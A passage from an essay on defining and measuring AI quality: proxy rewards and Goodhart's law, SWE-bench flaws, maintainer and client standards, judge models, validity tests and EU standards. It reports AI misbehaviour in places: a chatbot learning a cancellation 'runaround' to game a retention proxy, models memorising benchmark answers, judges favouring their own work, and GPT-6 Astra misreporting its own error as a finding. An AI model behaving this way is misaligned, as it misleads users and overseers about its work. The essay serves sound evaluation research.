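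Experiments by Gao and colleagues support this reply. Their gold standard was another language model, and nobody believes that its scores measured true quality. The proxies still failed, because the gold scores stayed fixed while the researchers optimised for something else. For Goodhart's law to apply, the standard has to stay fixed, but it doesn't have to be the right one.

Each party can therefore judge the same system by its own standard. A chatbot trained to reduce repeat messages might fail by the standards of the customer, who gave up, and of a company that wanted customers to be able to leave. A manager who only wanted a quieter support desk would call it a success. Sometimes the result is the same by every standard, so the parties don't need to agree on one. Probably no one would want a legal assistant that leaves out its answer nine times in ten, for example.

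The reply is weaker when a party has no settled standard. Many people could not say in advance how much agreement they want from a chatbot, and their views may change once they have used it. A party can also revise its standard after seeing the results. If OpenAI had announced in May that immediate user approval had always been its aim, the update would have counted as a success by that standard. Critics can show that a proxy failed only when there is some record of what the party wanted beforehand.

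### When a convenient definition becomes the target

A company can choose a goal that suits it and then train on a poor proxy for that goal. Suppose the subscription company considers a third kind of reply besides the guide and the offer. The runaround is friendly but sends customers from one menu to another until many give up. The figures are invented:

| Reply | Still subscribed the next day | Still subscribed after six months | Customers who could cancel with the reply alone |
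|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 10% | 8% | 95% |
| Offer | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Runaround | 60% | 5% | 20% |

The company wants lasting subscriptions, so it defines a good reply as one after which the customer is still subscribed six months later. This ranks the offer above the guide, the reverse of the customer's ranking. So far the company has only chosen a definition that serves its own interests, and customers who receive the offer instead of the guide are 10 percentage points less likely to manage to cancel.

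Six months is too long to wait for feedback, so the company trains the chatbot on the next-day figure. The chatbot learns to use the runaround, which has the best next-day figure but the worst one after six months. The company misses its own goal, and customers lose another 65 points. A better proxy would have prevented this second loss because the chatbot would have learned to use the offer again. It would not have learned to use the guide, because the company's goal differs from the customer's, however well the company measures it.

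The damage is harder to see if the company also reports the next-day figure as its measure of quality. A competitor with an honest guide would score 10% to the company's 60%, and repeating the test would give the same numbers. The test would miss the same things as the training, much as Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic and the reward both depended on length.

Real reward models make this combination more likely than the example may suggest. Gehrmann notes that they often include judgements specific to the company that built them, such as which requests a model should refuse. Arena's votes are public, but a developer who trains on them adopts the voters' tastes as its definition of quality. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model did well by that definition, but the version people could download did not.

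Optimising a system for one definition of quality may also make it easier to choose a definition that favours the system afterwards. Before training, different definitions often agree, since informative answers tend to be longer, more popular and more accurate. Training hard on one definition can weaken the correlation between them, which increases the gain from choosing the most favourable one. No study here has measured such a drop across a whole set of definitions, but the pattern follows from what Gao and colleagues found for two scores. It would mean that who picks the test affects the ranking of heavily optimised systems most.

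## Do standards taken from real work settle what counts as good?

People who pay for work or take responsibility for it already have to decide whether it is good enough. The maintainers of a software project accept a programmer's change or send it back, and a client pays for a design or asks for another. Evaluators increasingly use such decisions to define quality, partly because nobody invented them to make a particular model look good. This practice is most developed in software, where evaluators first defined good code as code that passes hidden tests, and later as code that maintainers would accept.

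### Passing hidden tests

Many software projects publish their code on GitHub, a website where users report problems (issues) and programmers propose changes (pull requests). The maintainers responsible for a project's code decide whether to merge a pull request into the main version. In 2023, researchers built the benchmark SWE-bench from issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix.

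Automatic tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue. Others passed before and are run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model must pass all the tests without seeing them. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on this selection, SWE-bench Verified, when they launched new models.

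In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

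OpenAI audited problems that models found hard, so the share of faulty problems across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

OpenAI's other reason was that the models' training data had included some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Because unfair tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, nobody could tell whether the best score at the time, 80.9%, was too low or too high.

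OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but the recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones, perhaps because models had memorised the answers or some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

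These are faults in the measurement. Someone could accept that good code is code that resolves the issue and ask for better tests. But maintainers expect more from a change than that it works.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

The evaluator METR first compared test results with its own staff's code reviews, on 18 tasks and with one model. It then recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, produced by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

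On average, the share of AI-written changes the maintainers would have merged was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points, but maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

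The 68% figure shows how much maintainers' decisions can vary. Some of the rejections may be due to METR's set-up, since the issues were old and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The maintainers also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so about half of the rejected changes were nearly good enough.

The adjustment is also rough because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a model's 34% could become anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

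Maintainers rejected some of the AI-written changes because the code did not fix the issue or broke other code. In those cases, the tests had failed to measure what they were supposed to. Maintainers also rejected changes that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests may have been accurate for these changes, and the maintainers were applying a different definition of good code.

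METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This seems to contradict OpenAI's findings about unfair tests. Part of the difference is probably that OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with. The reviewers also asked different questions, with OpenAI's engineers asking whether the tests could reject a correct change and METR's maintainers asking whether a particular rejected change was any good. The answers can differ because a change that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

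METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor usually can. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The study is strong evidence that passing tests differed from satisfying a maintainer in 2025, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

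### How FrontierCode grades

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainer's decision into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and rubrics for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks, so it took more than 6,000 hours of expert work.

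Several kinds of check replace the single set of tests. A language model first adapts the tests to the names the agent has chosen, so that good code doesn't fail over a function's name. The agent must also write its own tests, which the grading program runs on the old, faulty code. These tests must fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code would not have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a judge model reviews style and readability.

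A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The maintainers tested their rubrics by imitating a lazy programmer who wants a passing score for bad work. They also wrote good solutions that differed from the model answer, to check that those would pass.

One task shows how demanding this standard can be. The agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the change fails a blocking criterion. If somebody later altered where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. That matters to someone who expects to maintain the program for years, though not to someone who only runs it.

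Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks, 55% more repositories (collections of project code) and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should find and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Among the eight models in Cognition's comparison, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth.

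In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the comparison published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of the model's changes that clear every blocker must be at least that high, because a change that clears them all can still lose points for style. If those changes earned 85% of the available points on average, for instance, the share would be about 58%. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

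FrontierCode's standard for an acceptable change also seems stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked cases in the merged code. Human contributors might therefore fail some of these rubrics too. A project with high standards may want this, but "a maintainer would merge it" then means that a careful maintainer would merge it after 40 hours of thought.

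### Would a client pay for it?

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected projects that professionals had completed for pay. According to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

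The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates for newer models:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Of the benchmark's 240 projects, the best result rose from six to 38, far too large a change to be luck. But some of the rise may come from the newer agents' set-up, which included a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

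The Center for AI Safety describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept, but the evaluators who stand in for clients judge whether the work is as good as a professional's. These two standards can give different results because of price. The freelance projects cost nearly $600 on average, while the spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. A client on a tight budget might gladly take a slightly worse floor plan at a quarter of the price, even though the evaluators would fail it. Another client might reject even the professional's version.

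### What an employer expects

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

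*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items Epoch would use to judge an employee. In November, Hong reported 65% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

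Epoch would have rejected the work on every one of these tasks or sent it back for revision, although a score of 65% sounds like work that needs only a little polishing. The rubric items that a model meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like this could earn credit for being clear, well organised and correctly formatted even though its main conclusion was wrong.

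Whether a 65% draft is useful also depends on how long it takes to find its faults. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to do a task from scratch, and three and a half to fix the faults in a model's draft once they are found. If finding them takes two hours, the draft saves four and a half hours. If finding them takes seven, because the employee has to repeat most of the analysis, using the draft takes half an hour longer than starting from scratch. A score can therefore rise for some time without changing how much work an employer gives the model, and then one more improvement may make checking unnecessary.

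This has already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed chart-making from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still cannot do, but the average then covers only work that models have not yet mastered, so it understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

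### Whose maintainer, and whose client?

All these standards depend on whom evaluators ask. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of the original SWE-bench's 2,294 problems came from Django, a framework for building websites. A model that handled Django's code well would have an advantage on more than a third of the benchmark. METR's maintainers came from three other projects. FrontierCode began with 36 well-known projects whose maintainers expect strangers to read and extend their code for years. A founder who wants a working demonstration by Friday might reasonably prefer code that all these maintainers would reject.

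Using only jobs where the client accepted the work creates another bias. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a benchmark that the freelance marketplace Upwork built from 322 jobs that human freelancers had completed to a client's satisfaction. Each job therefore comes with a result that a real client liked, but the benchmark leaves out jobs where the brief was hopeless or the client and the freelancer never agreed. Working out what the client wants may be the hardest part of those jobs, so a model's score on the rest could overstate its ability.

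Evaluators who use real work can also disagree about the winner. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, while Epoch put it well behind Fable 5.2. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards". These claims are compatible because GDPx covers fields where AI is expected to be most valuable, while Epoch's tasks come from the daily work of one research group. Epoch's sample is also small, and a few tasks on which Astra did unusually badly could account for much of the gap. Epoch's results are most useful to people who do similar work.

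### Can a model do the grading?

Expert graders are expensive, so evaluators would like judge models to apply these standards. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened both versions of a project in real software and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. It adjusted the judge to match human evaluators on four older models, which they had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge was then far too generous to two newer models:

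| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help someone decide which of two models is better, but not whether either is good enough to use for the work.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and current agents are weak at using such software. The Center for AI Safety concludes that the judge has the same limitations as the workers it grades.

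A second possible cause, which the Center for AI Safety did not test, is that the newer agents had revised their work until an AI critic approved it. By Goodhart's law, such work should look especially good to another AI judge.

Judge models may also favour their own work. In her November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This would be a problem even without a leaderboard, because an agent working alone has to decide when it has finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it matches the general pattern.

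In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI reviewers were also more lenient than people. The investigation that relied on AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. The largest difference was over tests that checked too little. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based investigation.

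Judge models do better when they can see everything relevant to the task. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI that includes an Excel price quote and an email to a customer. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. FrontierCode uses a judge model for style but relies on ordinary tests wherever possible, which seems sensible.

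### Accepted work and useful results

Even a perfect judge of whether someone would accept a piece of work would not show whether the work did any good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracks 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly rubbish.

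It is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful software. The firm had made output a target, so developers had a reason to split one large change into two small ones or to start work that hadn't seemed worth doing before. A pointless feature can also stay in a product for years without anybody reversing it.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The 180% is the largest effect they found, so the usual gap may be smaller. But a gap makes sense if writing code is only one step towards a release. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes and make sure they work together, and faster coding can leave more changes waiting for review.

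Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. A security fix may matter a lot to existing users without attracting new ones, and users have limited time to try new software. A maintainer could therefore be right to merge all the extra changes, even if a manager is also right to ask what the company gained from them.

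## How can a definition be chosen so that others can check it?

An evaluator who takes a standard from real work still has to decide whose work and whose approval to use. No procedure can make that choice neutral, but the evaluator can let others see whom it favours and how the result would change under another definition. Several safeguards help, though all of them can fail.

### Seven tests of validity

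Suppose the subscription company announces that its new chatbot is more helpful than the old one, citing higher scores from a judge model. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement captures its concept.

| Test | What it asks | Applied to "more helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the measurement look reasonable? | A support agent notices that the judge never learns whether the customer managed to cancel |
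| Content validity | Do they cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | The rubric rewards politeness but ignores missing steps |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with trusted measures of the same or a similar concept? | The new chatbot should also do better when researchers watch customers use it |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | If the scores rise and fall exactly with length, the judge may be measuring length |
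| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related events outside the test? | Customers who get high-scoring replies should phone the support desk less often |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores confirm what people already know? | Replies with broken links should score lower |
| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the measure? | Staff may drop useful warnings that lower the score |

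Some of these tests can reveal a bad definition as well as a bad instrument. But a disagreement between two measures is clear evidence of a faulty instrument only if both measures use the same definition.

Some mathematics benchmarks have poor discriminant validity. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning.

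The seven tests have no pass mark. Wallach and colleagues ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, but admit that nobody can say definitively how much is enough. A company could therefore publish only the tests that went well.

Graders also need to be consistent. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share across the field may be lower. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. Even perfect agreement is not enough if, for example, the graders are judging conversations with simulated customers who don't behave like real ones.

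### Fixing the definition in advance

An evaluator can publish the definition, tasks, metric and rule for declaring a winner before running the test. This is called pre-specification, and it is meant to prevent selective definition. In the earlier example, a developer who could choose among ten definitions after seeing the results gained about 15 points on average, and having to choose beforehand removes that gain.

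Developers can currently choose a definition of quality after seeing their results. Baack et al. (2026) argue that the benchmark results in press releases and company blogs are a curated subset, unlikely to reflect everything a company tested internally.

Pre-specification works less well if the developer can already guess the results. A company that has spent months training a model knows roughly where it is strong and can commit to a definition that suits it. It could also register ten definitions and advertise only one. A public register of planned evaluations would reveal the other nine, but it wouldn't reveal that a definition was chosen to suit the model, so it is better for someone with no stake in the result to choose the definition.

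The plan may also turn out to be bad. If Chen and colleagues had committed in advance to running GPT-4's code with the formatting marks left in, their official result would have been the misleading fall to 10%. In such cases, evaluators can still publish the planned result, alongside the corrected one and the reason for the change.

### Showing how much depends on the weights

Readers can apply their own weights if an evaluator publishes a profile, meaning the separate scores behind a total. They also need prices. When it launched version 5.0 of its index in October, Artificial Analysis published these figures, among others:

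| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Many buyers would give up three points to pay an eighth of the price, but a ranking by score alone would put GPT-6.1 Sol third.

A profile with many tests creates a different problem, because each developer can advertise a test its model wins. If every test has its own axis, any model that comes first on one test is on the Pareto frontier, since no other model can match it on every test. Six models led at least one of the nine tests in October, so all six are on the frontier.

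An evaluator can make a profile easier to use by reporting how far the weights can move before the order changes. In October, Astra led Opus by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 11 on the physics test CritPt v2. At the index's own weights, that is an average lead of 6.8 points in science. Opus was one point ahead overall with science at 25%, so it must have led by about 3.6 points on average across everything else. If w is the weight on science and the other weights keep their proportions, then

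Opus's total − Astra's total = 3.6 × (1 − w) − 6.8 × w

This is positive when w is below about 35%. The totals are rounded and Astra's physics score comes from a lower effort setting than its total, so the true threshold could be from 25% to somewhat over 40%. Still, a laboratory that would give science half the weight can see that it should prefer Astra, even though Opus is officially first.

This kind of report can mislead too. The evaluator decides which weights count as reasonable, and a narrow enough range makes any ranking look secure. Changing the weights also can't account for tests that the evaluator left out. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a benchmark's design already reflects judgments about what is important, for instance in which languages it includes.

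### Who helps to write the definition

The people a definition will affect can often spot what it leaves out, as in the "inspirational" example, but evaluators have to ask them early. Wallach and colleagues warn that people may feel excluded if evaluators consult them only to validate a finished definition.

Consultation might also have caught a problem with simulated users. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations also predicted how well agents would serve speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) less accurately than they did for speakers of Standard American English. An AAVE speaker consulted early on might have asked whether the simulated users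 talked like them.

But a company might invite only people who are likely to agree with it, or listen and change nothing. The subscription company would have to look for customers who gave up on cancelling, since they are the least likely to answer a survey in the app. If Gallie is right, the participants may never agree. The company should then publish the objections it rejected, so that others can test the chatbot against them.

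### Audit trails and private tests

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With every score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to keep answers out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also score that part separately.

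SWE-Bench Pro shows why the second score matters. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish labels showing which 30% or so of the public tasks were broken. The model that scored 80.3% may therefore have solved anywhere from about 72% to all of the sound tasks, depending on how many broken ones it passed. With the labels, anyone who had the model's results could work out the real figure in minutes.

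Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. For instance, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without giving results for other companies' models or explaining how it had built or checked the test.

An audit trail helps with faulty measurement, but much less with a one-sided definition. The benchmark's publisher normally writes the audit trail and may not look very hard for mistakes. The trail can also have little effect on how people use a score. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about possible memorisation to their coding results and continued to report those results.

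Private test sets address memorisation more directly, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes an experiment in which the programmer Dan Luu had an AI agent spend a month building a program that searches text for patterns. Luu told the agent not to tailor the program to a public set of speed tests, but otherwise barely supervised it. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on those tests. On a set Luu had held back, it was ten times slower, and some searches took too long to be worth waiting for.

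Artificial Analysis doubled the private share of its index to 40% in September 2026 and raised it to 60% in October. That 60% includes AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and CritPt v2.

Outsiders cannot inspect secret questions. OpenAI could find the requirement for a function called `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified because the tests were public. If FrontierCode contains a similar fault, outsiders will have to rely on Cognition, which sells a coding agent, to find it. Private questions aren't completely private either, since an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test a model.

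Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by publishing samples. It chose the public questions for AA-Omniscience so that models get similar results on them and on the private ones. It also publishes a small version of AA-Briefcase and the software that runs it. A sample lets outsiders judge what kind of questions a test contains, but not whether a particular hidden question is broken. Evaluators could go further by letting an independent auditor see everything in confidence and publishing questions when they retire them.

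### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who studied the trade-off between breadth and stability with Guanhua Zhang, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and asks why benchmarks have worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions private, but they put the questions online, competed on them for years, and still made real progress.

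Hardt argues that the ranking of models carries over to new data much better than their scores do. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections, even one that researchers had made as different as possible, but their accuracy percentages did not carry over. For example, Koyejo reports in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers collected new ImageNet photographs in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

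Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Nobody outside a company knows what its model trained on, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He and Zhang had also found that combining many tasks makes rankings less stable. And when new models are at least as good as the model judging them, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of answers people have checked.

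Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the differences in preparation. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after giving each model the same extra training for each benchmark. They measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

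The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time without the extra training and 88% of the time with it. Even between two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after it. Rankings by perplexity also moved much closer to the benchmark rankings, which gives some support to OpenAI's side of the perplexity dispute.

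This is strong evidence that unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, the tests were mostly multiple choice, and outsiders usually cannot retrain the leading commercial models in this way. The method also defines a good model as one that would do the job well after training, rather than one that does it well now. That definition suits a company that plans to adapt an open model, but not a company that wants to buy a finished chatbot.

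Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass when a developer uses it to find out whether a change is an improvement, and to a certificate when somebody uses it to decide whether a system is ready. The developer only needs the benchmark to rank versions correctly, and a mistake usually wastes some training. If the benchmark is used to decide whether a system is ready, it has to measure the level of performance accurately, and an error may harm other people. Hardt's evidence about rankings is therefore of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether the best model is good enough.

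### Standards and the law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. It also requires providers to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which metric. It does not specify which metric to use or what level of accuracy is enough. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that cover accuracy along with areas such as risk management and human oversight. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each standard and, if satisfied, list it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators will then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement.

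The draft standard ISO/IEC 23282 covers measuring the quality of a language system's output to assess the system's "functional suitability", according to the German standards institute's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026). It includes automated metrics such as BLEU and perplexity, protocols for human evaluation, criteria for quality and errors, and methods for individual tasks. Two companies that both followed the standard could compare their results more reliably, but each would probably still have to decide what a good reply should achieve.

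Neither ISO/IEC 23282 nor the accuracy standard appears to be finished. Work on ISO/IEC 23282 began in February 2024, and DIN was collecting public comments on the draft until 4 November 2026. The status of the accuracy standard is less clear. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes part 2 of a draft on trustworthiness as covering accuracy and robustness, with comments closing in January 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July, called part 2 "Transparency" and listed no general draft on accuracy, so the drafters have probably rearranged the series. The data sheet also listed ISO/IEC 25590, a guide to the output quality of generative AI, as still in development.

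CEN and CENELEC (2025) wanted the main standards ready by the end of 2026. To speed things up, they asked for a small group of experts who were already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which gives fewer people control over the wording. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, the original request for standards called for measures to help small companies and civil society take part alongside large companies. The European Ombudsman describes a complaint that followed questions to the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, explains that any interested party in a member country can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

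Even a fair committee could fix a definition too early. A 2024 standard for cancellation replies might have required numbered steps, and it would now penalise a chatbot that cancels the subscription itself. A standard built from existing tests would also repeat their gaps. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the AI Act's list of model capabilities. Most of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight. Koyejo adds that developers will optimise for whatever standard a regulator writes into a rule.

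These are good reasons not to write one definition of quality into law for every use, but weaker reasons not to require companies to publish the definition they chose, how they measured it and who graded the results. A disclosure rule can stay the same while the definitions change, and a company gains less by optimising for it. Without any standard, each developer chooses its own definition, which does little to protect the customer's view of quality.

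### A specification for the cancellation chatbot

The subscription company could use most of these safeguards without much expense. Before comparing its old and new chatbots, it might publish the following:

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | One version is better at letting customers who have decided to cancel do so |
| Success | The account shows a cancellation within 15 minutes, and the customer has not contacted the support desk |
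| Sample | The next 2,000 customers who ask how to cancel, half for each version at random, including those who leave halfway |
| Discounts | Customers who accept an offer do not count as successes, but the company reports their number |
| Winner | The version that leads by at least five percentage points; a smaller lead is a tie |
| Other results | Time taken, cost per conversation, and the share of customers who give up |
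| Consultation | Support staff and former customers, including some who struggled to cancel, comment on the draft, and the company publishes their objections |
| Audit | A consumer group checks 200 anonymised conversations against the account records |
| Expiry | The company reviews the definition after a year |

With 1,000 customers per version and success rates near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so a five-point lead is unlikely to be luck.

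Suppose 80% of customers cancel with the old version, 2% accept a discount and 18% give up. With the new version, 74% cancel, 14% accept a discount and 12% give up. The old version scores six points higher under the published definition. The sales manager objects that a customer who happily takes a discount shouldn't count as a failure. If v is the value of an accepted discount as a fraction of a successful cancellation, the old version scores 80 + 2v and the new one scores 74 + 14v.

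The new version leads when v is above 0.5, but by five points only when v is above about 0.92. The old version keeps a five-point lead only when v is below about 0.08. Between those values, the comparison is a tie, so the company's announcement should say that the old version won because accepted discounts counted as zero. A month later, the company could phone the 160 customers who accepted an offer and ask whether they are glad they stayed, which would give it a better estimate of v.
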